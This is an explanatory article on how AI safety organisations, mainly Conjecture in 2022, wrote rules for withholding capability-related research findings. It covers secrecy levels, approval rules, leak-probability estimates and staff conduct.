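# Infohazard and disclosure policies at AI safety startups and nonprofits

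## What is an infohazard policy, and why did AI safety organisations start writing them?

An infohazard policy is a set of written rules for findings that could cause wide harm if they spread. The rules cover which findings an organisation restricts, who may know about them and how they may be released. Such policies are mainly for fields where knowledge itself can be dangerous. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to protect the long-term future, gave biological risk and AI safety as examples when it studied the subject before launching anything.

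In AI safety, infohazards are mostly findings about capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. A group working on AI safety sometimes finds a way to make AI more powerful or cheaper to build, and then has to decide whom to tell. A few organisations have written policies for making that decision. The fullest published one came from Conjecture, a London startup, in July 2022.

### Two meanings of the word

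"Infohazard" is short for "information hazard", which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom set aside false information, such as a report that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because everyone already agrees that falsehoods do damage. His examples range from film spoilers to the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

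Bostrom also sorted these hazards by the kind of information passed on, and some of his categories are useful for AI. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard needs only the general idea. Once a well-prepared physicist has heard that fission could drive a bomb, the details can follow, and a demonstration that the bomb works is also a strong hint. An attention hazard can arise even from published material, because someone looking for a way to do harm has many options to search through, and pointing out the potent ones shortens the search. The counterparts in AI research are, in the same order, a program that trains networks faster, the principle behind the program, and the news that a serious laboratory has taken up a published method.

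Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) opens by distinguishing two quite different senses in which people use "infohazard". One is information that harms the person who hears it. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called these "direct information hazards" in a 2020 lecture. The video script *Can knowledge hurt you?* describes them as relatively rare outside fiction, and one of its examples is the Monty Python sketch about a joke so funny that people who hear it die laughing.

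An infohazard can also be information that makes a collective disaster more likely if it spreads or reaches the wrong people. The person who learns it isn't especially harmed and may benefit greatly. This is the sense that matters for AI safety organisations, and it calls for a different kind of protection. People will usually heed a warning about information that would hurt them. They have much less reason to do so when the information is valuable to them and the harm falls on everybody, so whoever has the information must withhold it.

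Some people in the field objected to using one word for both. On 15 July 2022, two weeks before Conjecture published its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info". LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, lists the post under *Information Hazards*, along with later posts by Thane Ruthenis that use the rival term "exfohazard". Conjecture kept the word "infohazard", although Yudkowsky was among the people who gave it comments on its policy.

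### How safety research turns up capability findings

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but it can also produce ideas for making them more capable, which may be unsafe to publish. Conjecture was therefore certain that some of its employees would end up working on infohazardous projects.

One way this happens is that researchers come to understand models better. Interpretability researchers study how a trained network computes its answers, hoping to spot dangerous behaviour before it appears. Suppose a team studying how a language model recalls facts discovers that a third of its layers contribute almost nothing. This helps safety work, since there is less of the network to inspect. But any company that reads the result can leave those layers out, train the same model for less money, and spend the savings on a bigger one. The team cannot publish the finding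 for its safety benefit without also showing companies how to train models for less.

The other, more direct way is by making models more useful. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, argued in the comments under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* that poor alignment may be one of the main things limiting how useful current models are. A model that fails to follow half of its instructions is a poor product, and fixing this removes a bottleneck for every company that wants to sell such models. Leahy thought it "almost guaranteed" that serious work on aligning present-day kinds of AI would produce ideas that remove such bottlenecks.

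This is a problem only if faster progress in AI is bad, which Conjecture's staff firmly believed. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can, was not many years away, that several companies were racing towards it, and that those companies did not really listen to the organisations concerned with safety. On that view, every shortcut in training reduces the time left for solving alignment. Someone who expects AGI to arrive late, or to be harmless, would see the same shortcut as ordinary engineering progress.

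In discussing military research, Bostrom considers a country that is already far ahead in weapons technology. If it invents a new generation of weapons, the designs eventually leak and its rivals catch up. Its lead may then be no larger than before, but both sides have more destructive arsenals. Bostrom concluded that a leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might do best to advance as slowly as it safely can. The reasoning applies more strongly to a safety group that doesn't want to race, because a faster training method gives the group little beyond cheaper experiments, and if the method leaks, the people the group most wants to slow down can use it.

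Bostrom catalogued ways in which information can do harm, but did not try to weigh them against the benefits. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, since ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. Calling a finding an infohazard therefore means that somebody has to decide whether it should stay secret. An infohazard policy sets out who decides, and what happens to the finding in the meantime.

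### Trade secrets, spies and bad publicity

An infohazard policy is meant to protect everyone, while ordinary commercial secrecy protects the company, though the two can look alike from outside. Bostrom uses "intellectual property hazard" for the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge and weakens its position. He uses "development hazard" for the danger from progress itself, which does not depend on competition between particular firms. A company will license a trade secret for the right price, but it should refuse to sell a training method at any price if it believes the method endangers everyone.

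The same information can be both a trade secret and an infohazard. A for-profit company that finds a much faster way to train networks may keep it secret because it is worth money, because the company sincerely thinks it is dangerous, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from its silence. Bostrom warned that rules restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people inside a culture of secrecy gain status from access to deeper secrets and learn to use those secrets for their own advancement.

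An infohazard policy is also separate from a security policy against spies. Conjecture wrote that its rules were meant to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and that it would deal with spies in other documents. Guarding against spies requires encryption, locked rooms and background checks. An accidental leak usually starts with a well-meaning employee who talks about work at a party without realising that the topic is restricted, and a clear rule about what employees may say and to whom helps prevent this.

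Conjecture also wrote that its policy covered infohazards related to AGI capabilities, and not "PR hazards, reputational hazards, etc." Without this limit, a manager could declare almost any embarrassing fact too dangerous to discuss, and the staff who knew about it would be bound to silence for reasons unrelated to safety.

### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Before Conjecture wrote its policy, MIRI, a nonprofit in California, announced in 2018 that most of its new research would be nondisclosed by default, meaning that results stay internal unless someone decides to release them. Conjecture, which grew out of a project that stood for openness, added a detailed, public set of rules.

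EleutherAI began in July 2020, when Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. GPT-3 was OpenAI's large language model of that year, which the company had not released for others to download and examine. The volunteers published the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of 2020. They then published a series of models, ending in early 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. They did this partly for safety reasons. EleutherAI holds that a handful of companies should not decide the future of the technology alone, and that independent researchers must be able to study the models.

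EleutherAI has trouble keeping information private because it still runs mainly through a public Discord server, where it draws no strong line between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators. Anything said in an open channel there is effectively public. In the comments under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Leahy acknowledged that the group had run into problems with infohazards and that there were obvious limits to how well anyone could contain information in such an open setting. He also thought its members had shown remarkable restraint in not releasing every interesting discovery. He later added that EleutherAI had delayed some discoveries and never released others, but he did not describe them, and there is no evidence for this beyond his statement.

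Conjecture introduced itself to the field on 8 April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). Leahy and Black had founded it with Gabriel Alfour, and the founders and early staff were mostly EleutherAI alumni and formerly independent researchers. It was a for-profit company that planned to fund alignment research by selling products, though it had not yet decided which ones. It raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mainly from venture capitalists and other private investors, and the founders kept control of the company. Its backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

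Conjecture's first research agenda had three main parts. One treated language models as simulators, systems that can play out many characters and kinds of text without having a fixed goal. Another was to develop interpretability methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), for instance by having one model label the internal parts of another. The last was a history and philosophy of alignment research, meant to recover ideas the field had dropped too early. Conjecture also planned to train and study state-of-the-art models, "without pushing the capabilities frontier". Apart from the historical work, this is the kind of research one would expect to produce capability findings.

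Conjecture said in its launch announcement that it would aim to post regularly on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers. But its publication model was "non-disclosure-by-default", and it would review all work internally for infohazards before sharing it.

Two readers asked in the comments about the contrast with EleutherAI. Leahy's reply is the clearest account of the founders' thinking. He denied that Conjecture's policy was a reversal. EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything, he wrote, and would not have released a model that beat the state of the art or was unprecedentedly large. (The release of GPT-NeoX-20B is consistent with this, since the model set a record only among open models and was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.) But he granted that Conjecture's approach was "a bit of change". EleutherAI would continue to work in the open, while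 Conjecture would keep its models and findings private by default, with exceptions decided case by case.

Leahy's main argument was that a company can later publish a result it withheld by mistake, but cannot take back one it published by mistake. A default of silence gives people time to think before they publish. He wanted any spread of information to be intentional, but he did not want to make publishing as hard as possible, and he expected that deliberation would often end in publication.

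The argument is good as far as it goes, but it understates the harm of delay. While a company deliberates, other safety researchers go without a result that might have helped them. A default also doesn't prompt anyone to revisit a withheld finding, so a pause can become permanent unless someone has the job of reopening the question.

Leahy promised in the same reply that Conjecture would write a proper infohazard policy and consult outside alignment researchers on what to publish. Conjecture published the policy sixteen weeks after the launch and explained in it why the founders had not simply found EleutherAI more computing power. They argued that alignment needs coordinated organisations whose management and information structures let people deploy resources in a trustworthy way. An employer can also ask staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and dismiss anyone who deliberately breaks them,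 which is hardly possible with volunteers on a public server.

Conjecture published most of its policy, leaving out the part that described how it stored its secrets. It published the policy partly because people had written a lot about infohazards but very little that an organisation could follow. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* index includes a post titled "Needed: AI infohazard policy" by Vanessa Kosoy, another of the researchers who commented on Conjecture's policy. Conjecture also hoped that other groups would adopt similar rules, so that researchers from different organisations could talk more freely, knowing what the others might pass on. And it wanted outsiders to be able to hold it accountable for following the policy.

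## What did Conjecture's 2022 policy treat as dangerous, and how did it classify it?

Conjecture's 2022 policy covered only one danger, information that would help someone build more capable AI on the way to AGI. To hide other kinds of information, the company would have to extend the policy's scope explicitly. The policy bound employees, interns and outside collaborators. It was not retroactive, and Conjecture described earlier staff statements about infohazards as informal.

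Conjecture's policy used the term "direct infohazards" without defining it. The term can't mean what Sandberg meant by "direct information hazards", because those hurt the person who hears them. Judging by the policy's examples, Conjecture meant information that speeds up AI development in a few short steps. An essay that persuades investors to put money into AI might also speed it up, but through many more steps.

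Conjecture published the rules to make itself accountable, to help organisations talk more freely, and to get suggestions from readers, since its own reviewers had disagreed about parts of the text. For the time being, trust between organisations would rest mostly on reputation. Anyone who leaked an agreed secret would permanently lose their good name, which Conjecture thought was enough of a deterrent while the field was small.

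### The five presumptive infohazards

The policy contains no test for deciding whether a finding is dangerous. Instead Conjecture listed five examples of leaks that staff should presume to be harmful:

1. leaking code that makes networks train faster;
2. leaking a new technique that does the same;
3. leaking a specific new theory that leads to such techniques;
4. letting outsiders know that Conjecture has used, built or deployed an already published technique for faster training;
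5. letting outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in using, building or deploying one.

Conjecture called the first three obvious. They differ in how much work the recipient still has to do. An engineer can run leaked code the same day, but has to write the code for a technique that was only described, and has to turn a theory into a technique before coding it.

The last two are less obviously dangerous, because anyone can already read about the technique. Conjecture said they draw more attention to ideas that do harm when people take them up, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

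*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), written two years after the policy, shows how this could happen. It started from research on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If the model has seen A followed by B, they raise the probability of B the next time A appears. An ordinary model needs at least two layers to do this. The team, at the Chinese company Baichuan, changed the attention mechanism, through which a model draws on earlier words, so that one layer was enough. The change adds only four adjustable numbers to each attention head, and the team found that it improved performance or sped up learning in models of up to 19 billion parameters.

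Researchers publish many such proposals, and a company can't afford to test them all at full scale. If it learned that a respected team had used this change in its own models, it would have good reason to test that change first. Someone on the team could reveal this without sharing any technical details.

The harm this does depends on who is paying attention. Conjecture was a new company in 2022, though GPT-NeoX-20B had given other engineers some reason to care about its founders' choices. The argument is weakest for methods that every laboratory already uses. Read literally, the fourth item would stop an employee from mentioning even a textbook training algorithm, since that is also a published technique for training networks faster. Conjecture can hardly have intended this. The examples were only presumed to be dangerous, and staff could take doubtful cases to the project leader or to Leahy,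 the infohazard coordinator.

The fifth item also makes it harder for engineers to get outside help. An engineer who can't get a published method to work would normally write to its inventors or ask on a public forum, but either would reveal the company's interest in it.

All five examples concern the speed of training. None covers a better way of prompting a finished model or a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, though Leahy had named the latter as a likely by-product of alignment work only a few months earlier. Both fall within the policy's general scope, but an employee would have had to work that out without an example.

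### Secret, private and public

Conjecture classified information as secret, private or public. Staff could share secret information only with named individuals, some of whom might work elsewhere. They could share private information with members of stated groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. They could share public information with anyone.

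Each secret project had an access document listing exactly who knew about it. Private projects had vaguer boundaries, because staff did not have time to record every conversation in which they exchanged ideas. Conjecture called this vagueness a necessary evil and told staff to use the private level sparingly. Staff could not put private information in a paper or on a forum such as LessWrong, and could share it on chat platforms only in small groups where they knew who was reading.

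Staff could share anything classified as "public", for example by telling their mothers or posting it on Twitter, but Conjecture wrote that this didn't mean they should. It also told them to assume that anything made public would stay public permanently.

In the advice attached to the policy, Conjecture told employees to treat potential infohazards that nobody had classified yet as private by default. Private was the level Conjecture liked least, and employees were supposed to get these ideas formally classed as secret as quickly as possible.

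The levels could apply to a repository (a store of code and its history), to all or part of a project, or to a single idea. Conjecture preferred to restrict whole repositories and projects, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than of a hundred. Suppose a project has produced forty insights, twelve of them dangerous. If the company restricted only those twelve, a researcher would have to remember the status of each insight before mentioning it to a colleague, instead of just remembering that the whole project is restricted.

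The other twenty-eight insights then become secret as well. Conjecture called the method crude and expected it to restrict more than necessary. The members of a secret project could agree in writing to whitelist particular facts, but everything else related to the project stayed secret, including results that could only help safety research. It therefore mattered a lot how easily a project's secret status could be removed.

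### Assigning and changing a level

At the start of each project, its leader and the coordinator met to propose a level. They first had to settle what information the project covered, in what form it already existed (a document, some code, a forum post), and who knew about it or needed to.

Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator would normally accept. If Leahy wanted to refuse, he had to show that the matter was too complicated to accept straight away, and even then his answer might change later. Any new project that could "conceivably" lead to progress in capabilities was to start as secret. Conjecture promised to write better guidance on this clause after trying it for some months.

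Once a project had a level, anyone could propose changing it, but the conditions depended on the direction.

| Change | What it required |
|---|---|
| New project starts as secret | A request from anyone; the coordinator accepts by default |
| Secret to private | Agreement of every project member and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Agreement of every project member, and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
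| Public or private to secret | A case made by the proposer; agreement of the coordinator and usually the project leader |
| Public to private | Conjecture advised against it |

Projects were easiest to make secret at the start. Once a project was under way, anyone who wanted it kept secret had to make the case for it. Conjecture urged care because a clumsy attempt to hide something can draw attention to it, known as the Streisand effect. Bostrom had likewise argued that someone who notices others hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into it. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

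A secret project apparently had to become private before it could become public, so its members had to agree unanimously twice.

The arrangements for outside review were also unfinished when the policy came out. Conjecture was considering four alignment researchers as reviewers (Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth), but none had confirmed. The policy did not set the number of reviewers or define a "strong majority". The corresponding clause of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a later version on the company's website, does not name any reviewers.

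### How hard it was to release something

A unanimity rule becomes much stricter as a group grows. If each of *n* members independently agrees to a release with probability *p*, the chance that all agree is *pⁿ*. If each member agrees with probability 0.95, a team of three would release the project 86% of the time, a team of ten 60%, and a team of twenty 36%. At a probability of 0.90, the team of ten would release it 35% of the time.

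A reader commented under Conjecture's policy that the more people at the company know a secret, the harder it is to share it with the rest of the company. This is backwards, since a secret known to twenty people is already closer to common knowledge than one known to three. The reader considered this a minor bug and wanted a requirement that grew more slowly than the number of people who knew the secret. That would also have spread the decision more widely when only a few people knew the secret.

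The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because colleagues don't decide independently. They discuss the evidence, and someone with a mild doubt may be persuaded. But discussion doesn't help if one member is firmly opposed, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

The outside review lowers the odds further. Conjecture gave no numbers, but suppose three of four reviewers must approve a proposal and each does so with probability 0.8. They would then approve 82% of proposals. If a team of ten has a 60% chance of agreeing, the chance of meeting both requirements is about 49%.

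There is still a good reason not to let one person release a finding alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but sometimes misjudge whether an action would do good. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. In their model, each member's estimate of an action's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person wrongly approves a harmful action with a true value of −1 about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50%. In one of their imagined cases, which is close to Conjecture's situation, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but the one who disagrees mentions it at a conference.

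Requiring unanimity solves this problem but creates the opposite one, because the most pessimistic person now decides. Bostrom and colleagues noted that the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If a beneficial release has a true value of +1, each member of a ten-person team recognises this about 84% of the time, but all ten do so only about 18% of the time, so somebody blocks the release in more than four cases out of five.

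They also suggested how a conscientious member should vote under such a rule. A member considering blocking a release should imagine that everyone else favours it, since a single objection changes the outcome only in that case. The member should then ask whether the worry is still convincing if nine colleagues have seen the same results and think it mistaken. If everyone did this, unanimity would block fewer good releases. Conjecture's policy contains no such advice.

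Leahy's point that a company can't take back what it has published justifies some bias towards blocking, provided that someone reviews the decision later. The published rules set no expiry date on secrecy. They required project leaders to check the lists of people and the whitelisted facts in quarterly reviews, but didn't require anyone to ask whether a project still needed to be secret.

Ben Pace, who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, raised the problem of speed in the same comments. He found the document thoughtful but called his first impression "worrying". He opposed consensus in any organisation that needs to move fast, and proposed that one person should own each decision. Failing that, he suggested that some number of people together could veto that person's decision, so a single doubter could no longer stop a release.

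Pace also expected the outside review to be slow. In his experience, days of work can take outsiders months, and Lightcone tried to avoid depending on them at all. He didn't object to consulting outsiders, but suggested getting them to promise a vote within about a month of being asked. For changes of level, he suggested that the coordinator give an opinion within five working days, then either refuse or start the process so that the change happened within two weeks of the request. He added that he found secrecy a heavy personal burden and that nobody should take his points too strongly. The published rules have no deadlines, so his worry about delay seems justified.

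### One finding, from idea to publication

A Conjecture researcher working on a public interpretability project might want to know which training texts cause induction heads to form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, later studied this question in small models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each piece of training text contributed to the heads and found that repetitive material, such as the markup used for web data and scientific papers, contributed a great deal. The heads formed sooner when they repeated the most influential pieces during training and later when they removed them. Repeating or removing randomly chosen text had no such effect.

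Before she begins, the researcher has to judge whether the experiment might produce a capability finding, a situation Conjecture discussed in its example scenarios. If she thinks it might, she should talk privately to the project leader or the coordinator, who could set up a separate secret project to find out. If she thinks the chance is very small and the idea is useful for alignment, she can discuss it normally. The policy gives no numerical threshold between the two cases. Her question is about how models work, so suppose she considers the chance very small and carries on in public.

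Then she finds a way to make the heads form sooner. Chen and colleagues did this by having a language model pick out patterns in the influential texts and write code to generate more text like them. The artificial text sped up the formation of induction heads in models of several sizes.

It isn't clear that this counts as a technique for training networks faster, because speeding up one part of the model is far from training the whole model in less time. In the experiments with repeated and removed text, the heads eventually reached about the same strength either way. But the result could conceivably lead to something more, which is enough to make it secret by default. The researcher asks Leahy for a new secret project, and he accepts. This is much easier than making the existing public project secret, which would require her to prove her case and could draw attention to the change. She moves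 her code and notes to a restricted folder, and the people she has already told go on the list. If she has posted a graph in a public Discord channel, the company has to assume that it can't be made secret again.

Suppose that ten people join the project, test the method on larger models and find that it saves no training time overall. Conjecture's scenario allows for making a project public once it turns out to be safe, but the rules have no faster process for false alarms. All ten members and Leahy must agree to make the project private. To make it public, all ten must then agree again and persuade the outside reviewers, who have to learn about the work to judge it. Since the finding is harmless, each member might have a 99% chance of agreeing, which gives a 90% chance that all ten agree in a single vote. Release is therefore likely, but it could take months.

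Suppose the method does cut the cost of training by a tenth. The team will want to keep it secret, but the project has also produced a result useful for safety. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, strengthening the induction heads improved the models' ability to learn a task from examples in their input, and weakening the heads made it worse. This would help safety researchers understand where an important ability comes from. Conjecture's team could whitelist the result if everyone agreed in writing, but it would then count only as private. The team could tell Redwood, for example, if the access document listed Redwood, but could not publish a paper. Publishing would require the outside reviewers, who would have to decide whether the result alone might lead a capable reader to the cheaper training method.

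While they deliberate, another laboratory might discover the method and publish it. Even then, under the fourth item on the list, Conjecture's researchers could not tell anyone outside the company that they had used it.

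## Who was allowed to know Conjecture's secrets, and how were they handled?

Conjecture kept its secrets from most of its own staff as well as from outsiders. Under its "need to know" rule, employees could mention a secret to a colleague only if they judged that the colleague needed to know it. People on a secret project could tell others that they worked on secret projects, but nothing more. Conjecture wrote that, ideally, nobody without a need to know would learn what the projects were about, who worked on them or even how many there were.

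This rule has serious drawbacks for a research company, as Conjecture itself acknowledged. Researchers do better work when they can ask many people questions. Managers need to know what everyone is doing, or two teams may end up running the same project. Most ideas are useful only as "brain food" for somebody else, not as solutions. Conjecture restricted its secrets anyway, mainly because of a short calculation about leaks.

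### The chance that everyone keeps quiet

If each employee keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* employees leaks anything is *pⁿ*. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people. According to *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the company started in March 2022 with eight people, so the table gives both sizes.

| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Chance that all 8 do | Chance that all 30 do |
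|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 74% |
| 95% | 66% | 21% |
| 90% | 43% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with everyone in the company "will leak out". That is too strong for the top row, where 30 people have about a three in four chance of leaking nothing. Conjecture didn't explain where the three percentages came from or which it found most realistic. It also didn't say what period they covered, although it noted elsewhere in the policy that people find it easier to keep a secret for a month than for ten years.

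For comparison, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated yearly leak rates from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and bad forensic science at the FBI. The rates range from about 4 to 250 in a million per person. At the highest rate, his model gives 30 people a 93% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. Conjecture's middle figure, a 5% chance that a given person fails, is about 200 times Grimes's highest yearly rate.

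Conjecture's numbers may still be reasonable. Grimes wanted the lowest rates the cases would allow, so he assumed that all 30,000 agency employees knew about PRISM. He also counted only leaks serious enough to expose the whole affair. Conjecture was worried about an engineer mentioning a training trick to a friend, which probably happens much more often and may never be discovered.

Both calculations assume that people leak independently of one another, which is unlikely because colleagues have the same managers and pick up each other's habits. Suppose the company is equally likely to have a careful culture, in which each person is 99% reliable, or a careless one, in which each is 91% reliable. The average reliability is still 95% and the expected number of leakers among the 30 people is still 1.5, but the chance that nobody leaks rises from 21% to about 40% because people are more likely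 to leak together.

### What silos change

Conjecture divided its secrets among silos, groups of people who know about a project that they can't discuss with other colleagues. Suppose 30 people work in six silos of five, with one secret per silo, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret. The chance of no leak is still 21%, since all 30 people have to keep quiet. But each secret depends on only five of them, so it has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of staying secret. On average, about 4.6 of the six secrets would be kept, compared with 1.3 if all 30 people knew all six.

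The figure of 1.3 depends on the assumption that anyone who leaks gives away everything they know. An employee who joins a competitor and talks freely might do that, but a slip at a party is more likely to concern one project. If each person instead had a 5% chance of letting slip just one of the six secrets, chosen at random, about 4.7 secrets would survive on average with everyone knowing everything, which is no worse than with silos. Silos would then help only if people slip more often when they have more to remember. Conjecture thought they do, and restricted whole projects instead of single insights for the same reason.

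As infohazard coordinator, Leahy belonged to every silo. If he joins the six groups as a 31st person, as reliable as everyone else, each secret's chance of being kept falls from 77% to 74%, and the average number kept falls slightly, to 4.4. But the chance of losing all six rises from about 1 in 7,500 to at least 1 in 20, because he can expose all of them by himself. Conjecture accepted this because it wanted whoever ran the company to know about everything it was working on and everything it had deliberately left alone. On joint projects, the partner organisation's coordinator also had access.

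### Lists and new members

Members of a restricted project kept a list of who knew about it, called an access document, in a folder or code repository that only they could open. When a private project became secret, people who knew about it but would no longer work on it went on a separate list.

The access document also recorded any whitelisted facts, which members could share outside the project. For example, if a secret project needed most of the company's computers for two weeks, the members could whitelist the booking and tell the engineer who allocates the machines about it without revealing the project's purpose. Conjecture treated sharing anything else about the project as a breach, even by Leahy, who couldn't whitelist facts on his own.

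Any member of a secret project could propose adding someone. The member first discussed it with the project leader, then told all the current members and let them object. If anyone objected, Leahy made the final decision. If nobody did, he could still veto the newcomer, though Conjecture expected him to do so only when he had private information that adding the person would be a bad idea.

A lone objector therefore couldn't keep anyone out, but could stop the project from being released. The difference makes sense, because telling one more person is a much smaller step than telling the world. Still, if each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, adding a member reduces the chance that it stays secret by a twentieth, however many people already know it.

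In his comments on Conjecture's policy, Ben Pace proposed deadlines for decisions about access as well as for changes of level. He suggested that the coordinator should answer requests to add someone to a secret project within two days, and questions about sharing a private project the same day, ideally within three hours. He imagined a project taking two months longer than necessary because the coordinator was always busy and the team put off consulting three useful people.

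Sharing private information took less effort and didn't require a vote. An employee checked whether someone in the recipient's group already knew the information, discussed the general risks with the recipient, made clear which groups had access, and then notified others at Conjecture.

Only members could read an access document, so other employees couldn't use it to find out which topics were restricted. A researcher might independently think of something that a secret team was already working on. If she took the idea to Leahy, he would recognise it, but asking her to keep quiet might reveal that it was valuable. The published rules have no procedure for this other than adding her to the secret.

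### Speaking and writing

Conjecture told staff to share secret and private information by speaking, and to keep it out of messages and documents when possible. It admitted that writing is more useful, because a document can reach many people and is easier to digest. But writing leaves traces, often automatically and without the writer noticing.

Conjecture gave the example of Google Docs, which keeps earlier versions of a file, so someone who deletes a sensitive paragraph and then shares the document may be sharing the paragraph too. Staff were to share documents with other organisations only rarely, and then as view-only files open to specific people, not to anyone with the link. The view-only advice still works, because people who can't edit a document can't see its history, according to Google's help page *Find what's changed in a file*. The owner can also permanently delete the history,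 except for versions that someone has named.

The preference for speech conflicts with the requirement for a written list of everyone who knows each secret. Conjecture called the access document "a minor infosecurity hazard" but thought it important for coordination. This seems right, because although a thief who got the list would learn whom to approach, an employee without it would have to guess which colleagues were safe to talk to, and would sometimes guess wrong. Relying on speech would also leave few messages to show who had told what to whom after a suspected leak, a disadvantage Conjecture didn't discuss.

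### At conferences and at home

Conjecture attached six example scenarios and some further advice to its policy for staff to consider, but said these were not policy themselves. The later *Information Hazard Policy* on its website keeps the rules on access, speech and dismissal but leaves out the scenarios, the advice and the leak calculation.

In one scenario, a researcher from another alignment organisation asks an employee at a conference such as Effective Altruism Global what people at Conjecture are working on. The employee should name the public projects, and can add any private ones that the researcher's organisation already knows about. The employee may also say that Conjecture has secret projects, "even if you are not part of any".

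That last permission is useful because, if only people with secrets mentioned them, doing so would reveal who had them. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in *Meta-Honesty*. Someone who hid a fugitive last night might answer "I can't confirm or deny what I was doing", but the answer protects them only if they also give it on ordinary days. Yudkowsky thought this impractical in everyday life, where too many questions might touch on something worth hiding, but workable for a narrow question, such as whether a submarine is carrying nuclear weapons. A question about Conjecture's secret projects is narrow enough for all its staff to answer in the same way.

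In another scenario, someone at an informal meeting of alignment researchers mentions an exciting idea related to the employee's secret project, and the two may never meet again. Conjecture still wanted the employee to say nothing about the project or related ideas. Adding a person to a secret takes time, which Conjecture called "a feature and not a bug". The employee could ask how far the other person had got with the idea. But a few well-chosen questions can reveal that Conjecture is interested in a technique, and Conjecture listed such interest as a presumptive infohazard.

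In a third case, an employee realises just after a conversation that she has let something slip. Conjecture wanted her to speak to the project leader and the coordinator and decide with them what to do, rather than immediately ask the listeners to keep it to themselves. It set no general rule for what should happen next, because so much depends on the circumstances. A listener who had taken the remark for idle speculation might realise it was important only because of the warning.

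Conjecture told staff to take extra care around engineers working on AI capabilities, executives, public figures, influencers and people known for passing on dangerous information. It also warned them against bragging, "especially to romantic interests". However sure an employee was of his own partner, his colleagues would have to trust his judgement of someone they might not know, and he would have to trust their judgement of their partners. If all five members of a silo told a partner as reliable as themselves, ten people would know the secret, and the chance of it staying secret would fall from 77% to 60%. An employee who really wanted to tell a partner could ask the team to add the partner to the secret, though Conjecture thought it much easier not to bring the subject up.

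One reader commenting on Conjecture's policy thought that being able to say only "I can't talk about that" often does harm, and suggested giving staff approved statements to rehearse. Several people who knew the secret could check each statement in advance for what it might give away, so nobody would have to judge this during a conversation. But the company would then have to protect a collection of highly sensitive statements.

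### Admitting that there are secrets

Conjecture gave employees two instructions about revealing that they had secrets, and the two are hard to follow together. Under the policy, employees shouldn't volunteer that they were keeping a secret, but if someone asked directly, they should say that Conjecture had an infohazard policy that hid some things, and explain why. Conjecture called this "meta-honesty". In advice attached to the policy, Conjecture also told employees that it was usually easier and safer to avoid implying that infohazards existed, and to talk about other work.

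Conjecture took the term "meta-honesty" from Yudkowsky but used it for a milder policy. His *Meta-Honesty* proposed that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and, when asked, frankly describe the circumstances in which they would lie. Conjecture's policy required staff to be open about withholding information, and nothing in it told them to lie.

People can mislead without lying, however. Messinger and Critch, in *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, proposed that a person or organisation passes the test if each layer "hides but does not mislead about the information hidden within". Someone who says they keep their health private passes if they are hiding gout, but fails if they are hiding a cocaine business.

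As a company, Conjecture did well on this test, because anyone who read its policy knew that the company had secrets and what kind they were. An individual employee could still fail it. Suppose a researcher spends four days a week on a secret project and one on a public project, and when a stranger asks what she does, she mentions only the public one. The stranger gets the wrong idea of her work and has no reason to ask the direct question that would oblige her to correct it. She could avoid this by adding that some of her work is confidential, which the policy allows but the advice discourages.

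### Mistakes and dismissals

Conjecture asked current and future employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who intentionally broke the policy, including senior leaders, would be fired immediately. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, and everyone who knew the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy was the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide instead, and the company might bring in outside reviewers.

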